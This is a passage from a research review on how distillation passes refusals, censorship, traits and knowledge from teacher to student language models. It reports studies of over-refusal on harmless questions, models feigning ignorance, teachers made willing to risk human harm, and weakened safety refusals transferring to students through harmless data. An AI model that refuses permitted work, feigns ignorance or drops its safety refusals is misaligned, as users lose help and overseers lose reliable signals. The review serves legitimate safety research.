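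Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. Suppose someone asks the student about Taiwan's independence movement, and the model reasons for several paragraphs, then writes a fluent answer that leaves out everything the Chinese government would object to. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock replies, so they would probably count this answer as uncensored. Perplexity would count it as censored, because it asked human annotators and AI judges how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply.

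Both approaches have weaknesses. Counting fixed forms of reply misses subtler evasion. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of Naseh and colleagues' prompts, but that is weak evidence that its other answers were accurate. Casademunt and colleagues found that another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, rarely refused questions on censored topics but often answered them falsely. Judging answers for evasion can catch such cases, but the result depends on how full and critical the judges expect an answer to be. Perplexity's model card does not give its judges' criteria, and the company was comparing the student with its own product. Perplexity also used prompts in several languages, while Naseh and colleagues tested the students only in English.

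These differences can't explain everything, because *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports refusals in this student that Naseh and colleagues' method should have detected. The student refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and China's political system. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, from which DeepSeek built the student, refused none of these. In a sample of 300 replies, half of them refusals, the student skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. A typical refusal was an empty reasoning section followed by R1's apology. Naseh and colleagues looked for this form of refusal and one other, and found neither in this student.

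The choice of prompts may explain some of the remaining gap. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* used a search designed to find topics the model avoids, which shows that refusals exist but not how common they are in ordinary use. Still, many of Naseh and colleagues' prompts are also about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, so one would expect more than the 15 or so censored replies they found.

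Small differences in how a reply begins may also matter. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that when a model distilled from R1 received a harmful request, its first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether it refused. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistently different outcomes. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second student of R1, so both may have learned the pattern from their teacher. If the two censorship studies used software that formatted the start of the reply differently, the same weights could have produced very different counts. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by running both studies' prompts on the same software and scoring the replies with each study's method.

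This student uses R1's words on topics that Llama-3.3-70B was willing to discuss, which is good evidence that it inherited some refusals from R1. How often it refuses or evades is much less certain.

### Refusals the student already had

A student may also refuse because the model it was built from did. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, studied four models that Japanese companies had built from Alibaba's Qwen models. The companies continued Qwen's pretraining on Japanese text, often with fine-tuning afterwards, but did not distil the models from a teacher. Any Chinese censorship in the four models therefore most likely came from the starting weights.

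Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese and counted replies containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in 2024. The test set supports national requirements that a model refuse at least 95% of certain questions. On average, the 17 Chinese models gave such replies to 40.7% of the questions, the four Japanese models to 11.7%, and the four Llama models from Meta to 5.8%.

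The Japanese models varied widely around their average. Two never gave such a reply, one did so 11% of the time, and one 35.7% of the time, close to the Chinese average. All four had received further training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why two had lost the behaviour and two had kept it. They do not name the four models, so readers can't compare each one with the Qwen model it came from.

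Phrase counting can overcount or undercount inherited refusals here too. Some of the questions, such as one asking how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, would probably prompt a safety refusal from many models. One of the Llama models declined 21.3% of the questions, although nobody had trained it to follow Chinese rules. One Japanese model answered a question about Taiwan by declaring the island an inseparable part of China, which follows the official line but contains none of the phrases the researchers counted.

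To tell whether a student's refusals came from its teacher, researchers need to test the student before distillation as well as after. In DeepSeek's case, the starting model seems to have made little difference, since Naseh and colleagues found similarly low refusal rates in students built on Qwen and Llama.

### Teaching refusals on purpose

Developers sometimes use distillation to make a student safer, but training it on a cautious teacher's refusals doesn't always work. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in many languages, written to get round refusals, and collected its refusals. They then fine-tuned three small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on those refusals. On a separate test, all three complied with such prompts more often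 than before fine-tuning, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

The researchers trace much of the damage to "boundary" refusals, which are more nuanced than outright refusals. Removing these from the training data reduced the loss of safety and in some cases reversed it, though the students still got worse at school mathematics. All three students had already learned their own ways of refusing, and training on another model's refusals may have disturbed what they had learned. Similarly, harmless fine-tuning examples weaken a model's refusals more when the model did not write the answers itself.

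*SafeSteer* (2026) had more success with an even more extreme teacher, which the researchers had altered to refuse whatever it received. This teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The researchers used a form of on-policy distillation to pass its caution on to students built on four different models, and the students did not start refusing harmless instructions. A student can therefore learn from a teacher's refusals without copying how often the teacher refuses.

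Adding refusals to the training text can also make a model decline questions it could answer. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) trained small student models on text that included refusals, then gave them multiple-choice science questions with an extra option to decline. Declining was never correct, but some students chose it on up to 95% of the questions. Students declined most of the time even when refusals made up as little as 1% of the training text. When Rath removed the option to decline, the same students answered about as accurately as they had before training, so they had kept the knowledge.

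### Refusing different questions

After distillation, a student may refuse different questions even if it refuses about as often as before. Rath tested this with questions about social stereotypes, some of which give too little information to answer, so the right response is to decline. Rath compared each distilled student with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher, and counted how many of the original refusals became stereotyped answers.

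Some of these changes happen by chance, because a model picks its words partly at random. When Rath ran an untrained student twice with different random seeds, between less than 1% and 27% of its refusals turned into stereotyped answers, depending on the model. A distilled student has lost refusals only to the extent that it exceeds this floor. The result also depends on how often the student gives stereotyped answers in general, so Rath calculated

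lift = (share of original refusals that became stereotyped answers) / (share of all answers that are stereotyped)

A lift of 1 means the student is equally likely to give a stereotyped answer whether or not the original model refused the question. A lift below 1 means the student is still less likely to give one on questions the original model refused.

Rath also fine-tuned each model on the same 51,760 everyday prompts, using the dataset's own answers instead of the teacher's. Distillation preserved a few percentage points fewer refusals than this fine-tuning did where the original model refused consistently, but there was no difference where it was inconsistent. Most of the lost refusals may therefore result from further training of any kind, and a small additional share from imitating a teacher.

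Overall scores did not show this, and sometimes suggested the opposite. One student with 1.7 billion weights, distilled from a Gemma model, declined 59% of the questions it should have declined and appeared less biased than before. But the questions it declined had almost no relation to those it had declined before distillation. It also answered only 60% of a group of questions that did contain enough information, down from 99%.

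Safety refusals and knowledge refusals may also change differently. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.52% for ordinary post-trained models. But the distilled models declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training ended, when "I don't know" was usually the right answer.

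### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can learn to refuse from examples of refusal or from its own earlier training. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found another way for a student to inherit its teacher's traits, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student still acquired the trait. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same model, but not reliably when they came from different ones.

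A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights θ, and the teacher acquires its trait by moving to θ + d. Let J be a matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some text, such as lists of numbers, change when its weights move slightly. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on that text differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference then moves the student's weights by

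s = η JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

d · s = η |Jd|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about, unless the trait leaves the teacher's outputs on that text unchanged. If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between them has nothing to do with the trait, and the calculation no longer guarantees that the student picks it up.

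In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on refusal. They weakened the refusal direction in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to five different degrees. Each weakened model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. They also trained a control copy on the unweakened model's answers to the same prompts. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe replies to 100 harmful requests. It omits the mildest weakening, which had little effect on the teachers.

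| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher (%) | Llama-2 student (%) | Qwen2.5 teacher (%) | Qwen2.5 student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The researchers summarised the results as a transfer ratio:

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

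When the teachers' safety was weakened most, τ was 0.32 for Llama-2 and 0.61 for Qwen2.5, so the Qwen student had inherited more than half of its teacher's loss of safety without training on any harmful requests. The Llama student kept nearly all of its refusals until its teacher had lost almost all of its own.

The control students hardly changed, so the usual weakening from harmless fine-tuning does not fully explain the result. But some of the effect may have come from visible features of the training data. The teachers wrote ordinary answers rather than numbers, and a teacher with weaker refusals may add fewer warnings or begin more eagerly, which a student could copy. König and colleagues also did not test whether disturbing the teacher in a random direction would have a similar effect. The result for strong weakening, with 1% of replies garbled and a τ of 0.25, is more reliable than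 the result for the strongest weakening, where 19% of the Llama teacher's replies to the harmful requests were garbled.

Later work suggests that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student favoured the animal more than all its control models did in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining text in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between two different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. These transfers were small but far more frequent than chance would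 produce.

The type of data matters too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a strong transfer between different models. They made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk human harm in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train a smaller Qwen model and students from other companies.

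IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 51.5% of test scenarios when its teacher was the cautious version, and in 28.1% when its teacher was the risk-accepting one. This difference seems to come partly from a few word choices. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions in the answers. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of other positions did not shrink it.

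The students' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The two teachers complied with these requests at almost the same rate, so there was hardly any difference in refusal for the students to inherit. The result therefore doesn't show that refusals transfer less easily than attitudes to risk.

### An American student of a Chinese teacher

Companies that distil Chinese models want to know whether political censorship can pass to a student through unrelated training data. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested this in July 2026, and its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, describes the test in a forum post (cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*). The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the main student was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the training data was a set of finance problems.

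CTGT needed to distinguish censorship of Chinese topics from general caution about sensitive ones. It therefore wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different American companies scored how fully and accurately each reply dealt with the facts. Their scores correlated closely with 96 human ones, at 0.948. Subtracting the average score from 100 gives a measure of avoidance, and the gap between the Chinese topics and their matches indicates censorship. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* gives the results:

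| Model | Avoidance on Chinese topics | Avoidance on matched topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| Trained with its own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| Trained with DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student did not start censoring, even though its teacher censored heavily. Gorlla writes that every student stayed within one point of its starting model, but by these figures the student with DeepSeek's hints was 1.8 points away. That change was in the opposite direction from the teacher, so it is no sign of inherited censorship. In an example reported by Semafor, the answer from DeepSeek's model was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student's answer was that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

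The student had little opportunity to inherit its teacher's refusals. None of the training data mentioned sensitive Chinese topics, and the teacher did not write the answers. When GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek's model supplied a short hint, and the student trained on roughly the next 100 tokens that it wrote itself. There were only 176 such examples, whereas the students of Qwen3-32B trained on thousands of complete answers. Several readers of Gorlla's post objected that nobody should have expected censorship to pass through finance problems. He replied that the result matched the company's expectations, but that the debate needed data and that companies usually distil models for narrow tasks like this one.

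CTGT has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, and Gorlla told Semafor that some of them hesitate to use Chinese models because of inherited censorship. According to Semafor, the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese ones. The company has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test. The study covers one teacher-student pair and did not test whether safety refusals carry over.

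Gorlla said CTGT next planned to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student, such as Qwen. But DeepSeek and Alibaba pretrain their models separately, so a Qwen student, like GPT-OSS, would not share DeepSeek's starting weights. It might also already censor the same topics because of Alibaba's training. A student built from DeepSeek's own base model would be a stronger test of hidden transfer.

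## Whether a student model inherits the knowledge its teacher refuses to share

A student model can lose its teacher's refusals and still lack accurate answers, or it can keep both the refusals and the knowledge behind them. Suppose a teacher has learned that the statue protesters put up in Tiananmen Square in 1989 was called the Goddess of Democracy, but it replies to every question about the protests with an apology. A developer trains three students on the teacher's replies to thousands of questions, including some about the protests. Whether each student has the name after training depends largely on its starting weights.

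### Where each student could get the fact

A student that starts from random weights can learn only from the teacher's replies. If the teacher answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests with apologies, the student learns to apologise. It could learn the name of the protesters' statue, the Goddess of Democracy, only if another reply mentioned it, such as one about public sculpture in San Francisco, which has a replica. This is plausible, since DeepSeek's R1 discusses censored subjects when it summarises or translates articles.

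Some students, such as DeepSeek's distilled models, start as another company's pretrained model and may already have the name from that pretraining. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) suggests that such students take few facts from a teacher's reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen3 base models on reasoning that led to wrong answers, then tested them on the same problems. The 4-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on correct reasoning. If the model had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy on those problems should have fallen. But reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can contain many correct steps, so the student may have learned some facts from it.

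A student that starts as a copy of the teacher has the name from the outset, and distillation gives it no reason to change. In the usual form of distillation from probabilities, training raises or lowers the student's score for each possible next token t in proportion to

p_teacher(t) − p_student(t)

If the student is an exact copy of the teacher, this difference is zero for every token, so its weights don't change and it keeps both the fact and the refusal.

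### Matching a model that never learned the subject

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much the starting weights matter, using skills that are easy to measure. For the language experiment, they pretrained two models with 100 million weights each. They trained the reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. For the arithmetic experiment, they used models with 300 million weights. They trained the reference model on all four operations and the oracle on only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

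They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on text that included the forbidden subject. One student started as the reference model, which already knew Korean (or multiplication and division), and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle almost perfectly, so their outputs alone would have suggested that neither knew the forbidden subject.

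When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the two students on the forbidden subject, the one that had started as the reference model recovered its old skill quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. They repeated the test at several learning rates, in case one favoured a particular model, and found the same pattern at every rate.

A model can therefore behave almost exactly like one that never learned a subject and still have knowledge of that subject in its weights. The student with random weights had also processed a great deal of Korean text, but it was trained to copy the predictions of a model that hadn't learned Korean, so it could learn little of the language from them.

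### Distilling an unlearned teacher

Developers don't normally have an oracle, because making one means repeating the pretraining on filtered text. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with an unlearned copy of the reference model. Two of their unlearning methods were gradient difference and representation misdirection (RMU). The third, maximum entropy (MaxEnt), uses the loss

L = L_uniform + L_retain

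where L_uniform is lowest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability on the unwanted material, and L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on everything else. The methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised student of the same size, using the original pretraining text without labels. These students relearned the forbidden skills much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

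RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic. Before unlearning, the reference model solved about 87% of multiplication and division problems and about the same share of addition and subtraction problems. MaxEnt cut the first figure to 1.3% and left the second at about 80%, while RMU cut them to 6.8% and 62%. Distillation still helped after RMU, but less than after MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because the RMU teacher balanced forgetting and keeping less well. A teacher whose predictions still show some of the skill can pass it on to the student.

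### A cheaper version that damages the weights

Training a student from random weights takes about as many steps as pretraining it did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for a set of random ones. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each old weight to replace, and β sets the size of the random part. With α at 0 the student is the unlearned model, and with both constants at 1 it has entirely random weights. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each of the student's weights is 40% of the old weight plus 6% of a random one.

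The researchers then repaired the student by distilling the undamaged unlearned model into it. They stopped when it regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They measured how well it resisted relearning with

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is a model's performance on the forbidden subject after fine-tuning. R is 0 for a model that relearns as fast as the unlearned one and 1 for a model that relearns as slowly as one trained on filtered data.

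More damage made the student more resistant, but repairing it took more computing power. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in line with the computing power used, and even an α of 0.2 had a noticeable effect. In arithmetic, clear gains began at about 0.55. The size of the random part mattered much less than α. At its strongest, UNDO made the student as resistant as retraining on filtered data would, using 60% to 80% of the computing power.

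That saving is modest, given how expensive it is to pretrain a large model. The method makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning the teacher first adds little to the total cost.

The results on a real pretrained model were weaker. Lee and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2-2B on the biology and computer security parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark whose questions stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. They applied MaxEnt or RMU unlearning, damaged the model with α at 0.25, repaired it, and then tried to restore the knowledge in seven ways. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but MMLU scores were 4.88 points lower on average, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability.

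Heavier damage would probably have made the model more resistant, but the researchers couldn't repair a model damaged that much. Gemma originally scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and repair, it scored 49% at a damage level of 0.25, 37% at 0.35, and 25%, the score expected from guessing, at 0.6. The researchers distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount Google used for pretraining. In the small experiments, repairing a model damaged at 0.6 took 20% to 35% of the pretraining text. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with more computing power and the original text would do better, but they did not test this.

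### Whether unlearning adds anything to filtering

Critics have questioned whether distilling from an unlearned teacher improves on data filtering. They argue that the teacher works much like a classifier, since it outputs noise for text that looks forbidden and its usual predictions for everything else. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same few labelled examples and remove whatever it flags from the pretraining text.

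A classifier can label pretraining data for filtering, and the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used took little compute to run. Lee and colleagues' argument that filtering requires labels for all of the data is therefore a weak objection to filtering.

A student in distillation learns from the teacher's predictions as well as from the text, so filtering the text may not keep out everything the teacher knows. Suppose a developer deletes every document about the Goddess of Democracy, then distils a teacher that still knows about the statue. An article on Greek temples remains in the data. After the words "Goddess of" in that article, the teacher may give "Democracy" a small probability, from which the student can learn that the phrase exists. No text filter could catch this, because the probability comes from the teacher. Applying unlearning to the teacher first might lower it. The problem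 arises only in distillation, since a model pretrained on filtered text without a teacher has no such predictions to learn from.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, show that memorised information can leak through probabilities in this way. They trained a small teacher on 30% of all possible sums in a form of addition where totals wrap round at 113, and stopped when it had memorised those sums but had not learned the general rule. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the memorised sums and tested them on the rest. The students did better on these held-out sums than on sums the teacher had never seen, and with enough training sums they got every held-out sum right. They can't have learned the rule, because they were no more accurate than the teacher on the sums it had never seen.

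The effect depended on smoothing the probabilities, which makes the small ones larger and easier to learn from. With little smoothing, the students learned nothing specific to the teacher. The networks were tiny and the students had the same design as their teachers, so the size of any such leak between large language models is unknown.

The critics can respond that an unlearned teacher may pass on forbidden knowledge too. If unlearning only adds noise when a text looks forbidden, the teacher's predictions for the article on Greek temples will be the same as before unlearning. Settling the dispute requires measuring how much unlearning changes a teacher's predictions on harmless text, which Lee and colleagues' paper does not do.

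Defenders also point out that a developer can check and adjust an unlearned model's behaviour before paying for distillation, whereas the effects of a filter appear only after training. Critics answer that most unlearning is shallow. A model may pass test questions and still predict the forbidden material in the pretraining text, and the student will learn from the teacher's predictions on that text.

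### A teacher that only refuses

This last point matters even more for a teacher that has only learned to refuse. The teachers in Lee and colleagues' experiments performed badly on the forbidden subject in ordinary text. MaxEnt raised the reference model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would score about 12.45, so the reference model was predicting Korean almost at random.

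Refusal training has no such effect. Qi and colleagues found that it mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few words of a reply. A news article contains no request that the model could refuse, so a teacher that refuses to name the statue in conversation will probably still predict "Democracy" after "students unveiled the Goddess of". A student that starts from random weights and trains on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary text could therefore learn the name, even if the teacher never gives it to a user.

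Such an article usually states the fact, so the student could learn it from the article without the teacher. The teacher's knowledge would matter most where the developer had removed the articles on the subject and kept text that was only loosely related.

This conclusion rests on reasoning, because nobody appears to have published an experiment that distils a teacher that knows certain facts but refuses to share them, then checks whether the student has those facts. A direct test would use two teachers, one that refuses to discuss a subject and one that never learned it, and train a student with random weights from each on the same text. If the refusing teacher's student then learned the subject faster when trained on it, some of the knowledge must have passed through the teacher's predictions.

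This situation is realistic, because some developers use post-trained teachers on ordinary text. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on small models, compared teachers for pretraining a 3-billion-weight model. A post-trained version of Mistral Small 3.1 produced a stronger student than the base version did. The comparison measured general ability and did not cover refused subjects.

### Facts the teacher does express

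A student may fail to learn a fact even when the teacher's probabilities reveal it. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) invented 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, so that no model could guess the entries. Their students learned 20 of the tables. The teacher started from a student's weights and also learned the other five.

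After on-policy distillation from this teacher, the students answered 13.1% of questions about the five missing tables correctly, averaged over four models. When the teacher didn't know those tables either, the figure was 0.03%. The same method was much better at teaching skills. Students that learned from a different teacher to combine known facts in a new order solved 79.1% of problems with structures they had never seen.

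The form of the loss explains most of the difference. On-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL divergence, which weights each error by the student's own probabilities. If D is the total divergence at one position, training pushes up the student's score for the right token t with a strength of

p_student(t) · [log(p_teacher(t) / p_student(t)) + D]

Suppose the student gives the right digit a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.999, while the teacher does the opposite. With reverse KL, the push towards the right digit is about 0.014. With forward KL, which is more common in other kinds of distillation, the push is the difference between the two models' probabilities for that digit, 0.998, or about 70 times as strong. Reverse KL therefore does almost nothing to correct a student that gives the right answer very little probability. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy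 on the missing tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% in a Qwen model and from 33.0% to 94.1% in a Gemma model.

They found a similar gap with real information. They fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, and it then answered 84.6% of them correctly. Its student scored 11.3% before on-policy distillation with reverse KL and 9.6% afterwards, even though the training used those same questions. In a separate run, distillation from a teacher that was better at mathematics raised the student's score on competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. When companies train students this way, the students may learn a good deal of the teacher's reasoning but very few of its facts, even when the teacher does not refuse to share them.

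*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, by contrast, describes teachers that had trained on the questions of a science benchmark and then wrote only sequences of numbers. Four students trained on these numbers, and their average score on the benchmark rose from 26.3% to 29.4%. In the same paper, a habit of refusing that the researchers had planted in other teachers hardly passed to students through text.

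A control experiment on the smallest student makes that gain less impressive. Training on numbers from an ordinary teacher raised its score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points for numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher. The difference was larger on a second science test, where the score fell 2.6 points with the ordinary teacher and rose 6.3 with the trained one. That trained teacher had never seen the test questions, so the gain can't come from memorised answers. But most of the experiments were single runs, and a student can improve on multiple-choice questions just by getting better at choosing between options. The study gives some reason to think that knowledge can pass through unrelated text more easily than a conditional refusal can, but it doesn't show that any particular fact was passed on.

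### Rare facts that distillation loses by accident

Distillation can also unintentionally fail to pass on knowledge. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large teachers on a million passages from the web. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student on the same passages, and fine-tuned another small model on the passages directly. To test for memorisation, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50.

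| Model family | Distilled student (% of passages memorised) | Small model trained directly (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 3.45 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 8.90 |

The students memorised less than half as much as small models trained directly, although they were better at predicting new text. They mostly memorised easy passages. Of the 706 passages that the Pythia student could recite, the teacher and the directly trained model could both recite 676. The teacher had memorised another 1,955 passages that the directly trained model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. A student trained on text the teacher had written, instead of on the teacher's probabilities, memorised 50.

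Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the difference in training targets. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the exact next token, which forces a small model to memorise passages it can't otherwise predict. A distilled student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Where it can't match the teacher's confidence, it can spread its own probability over several tokens instead of memorising the passage.

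The study is only indirect evidence about rare facts, because reciting a passage is different from knowing the facts in it, and because these students started from pretrained models that had knowledge of their own. But a fact that appears in a handful of documents has much in common with a passage that only a large model can memorise. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that most of the knowledge in a training corpus appears there infrequently, and that common tests tend to hide failures on it.

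Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers rarely look for such losses because they judge a student mainly by its score on one or two benchmarks. A student that scores about as well as its teacher on a benchmark may not match it in other abilities, such as recalling rare facts or knowing when to decline. Wang proposes that developers publish a statement with each distilled model of what they checked, what the student lost and why they accept the loss.

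A small student could therefore fail to name the statue for reasons unrelated to its teacher's refusals. The name is one detail of a well-known event, and a student with few weights might not be able to store it even if its teacher had answered every question about 1989 in full.

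## What a refusal tells an observer about what the model knows

A user who asks about the statue and gets an apology has learned something about the model's habits. How much the apology reveals about the weights depends on how often the model would apologise with the name and without it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write K for "the model knows the fact" and R for the reply. Then

P(K | R) = P(R | K) · P(K) / [P(R | K) · P(K) + P(R | not K) · P(not K)]

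where P(K) is the user's estimate before the reply and P(K | R) is the estimate afterwards.

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the user starts out 90% sure that the model knows the name. The model refuses questions on this subject 95% of the time if it knows the answer and 90% of the time if it doesn't. After a refusal, the estimate is

(0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.855 / 0.945 ≈ 0.905

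Safety refusals and political censorship are typically triggered by the subject of the question, whether or not the model knows the answer. Such a refusal therefore does little to change an observer's estimate of how likely the model is to know the answer, and any change is upwards.

Suppose the model replies "I don't know", and that it does so 5% of the time when it knows the answer and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The estimate falls to 0.045 / 0.105, or about 0.43. Safety refusals and knowledge refusals share much of their mechanism inside a model, but they can differ greatly as evidence. Their strength as evidence depends on how likely the reply is when the model knows the answer, divided by how likely it is when the model doesn't. This ratio is about 1.06 for the first reply and one-twelfth for "I don't know".

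The result also depends on the starting estimate. For an obscure fact that the model has only a 10% chance of knowing, the same refusal raises the estimate to 10.5%, and the same "I don't know" lowers it to 0.9%. Asking ten times doesn't provide ten times the evidence, because the same learned tendency in the same weights produces all ten replies.

The second calculation assumes the model is well calibrated, meaning here that it rarely says "I don't know" when it does know. If it says so for 30% of the facts it knows instead of 5%, the estimate falls only to 0.82. Training can easily make a model deny knowledge it has. When Son and colleagues taught Llama and Gemma models to admit ignorance, the models also began to decline trivia questions they had answered correctly before. The calculation fails completely for a model trained to feign ignorance of a subject. If the model says "I don't know"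 equally often whether or not it has the knowledge, the estimate stays at 0.90.

### Replies that do not come from the model

Both calculations assume that the model wrote the reply. On a hosted service, a separate filter may have written it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied five such services in March 2025. They asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each version five times, and compared what appeared on the screen with what the server had sent. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Moonshot's Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14.

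The filters acted at different points, and some blocked a question before the model began to answer. Four of the five services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage in both forms of Chinese. Such a block is no evidence about the model's weights, because it would happen whatever they contained.

Other filters acted on the answer. When the researchers asked Qwen's service who leads China, the server sent a reply correctly naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content warning. The reply is weak evidence of what the model's weights contain, because the researchers had left web search on. Among questions that passed the input filter, Qwen's service completed a search 98% of the time and DeepSeek's 15% of the time.

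Users can't easily tell whether a filter or the model refused a question. DeepSeek's input filter gave no warning, so its message looked like an ordinary refusal. Repeating the question can help, because input filters in four of the services blocked the same questions on all five attempts, whereas refusals written by the models appeared in about three attempts out of five. But filters on answers were also inconsistent, and blocked only 29 of 349 affected questions every time. Comparing languages can also mislead. Qwen's input filter blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but the service usually answered them in Chinese.

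Local copies have no such filter unless someone adds one, so a refusal from the file in the opening example would come from the weights.

### Gaps in the training text

A model may also be unable to answer because censors had already removed the subject from its training text. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to distinguish such gaps from deliberate restriction by developers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned events and people that the Chinese government is known to censor.

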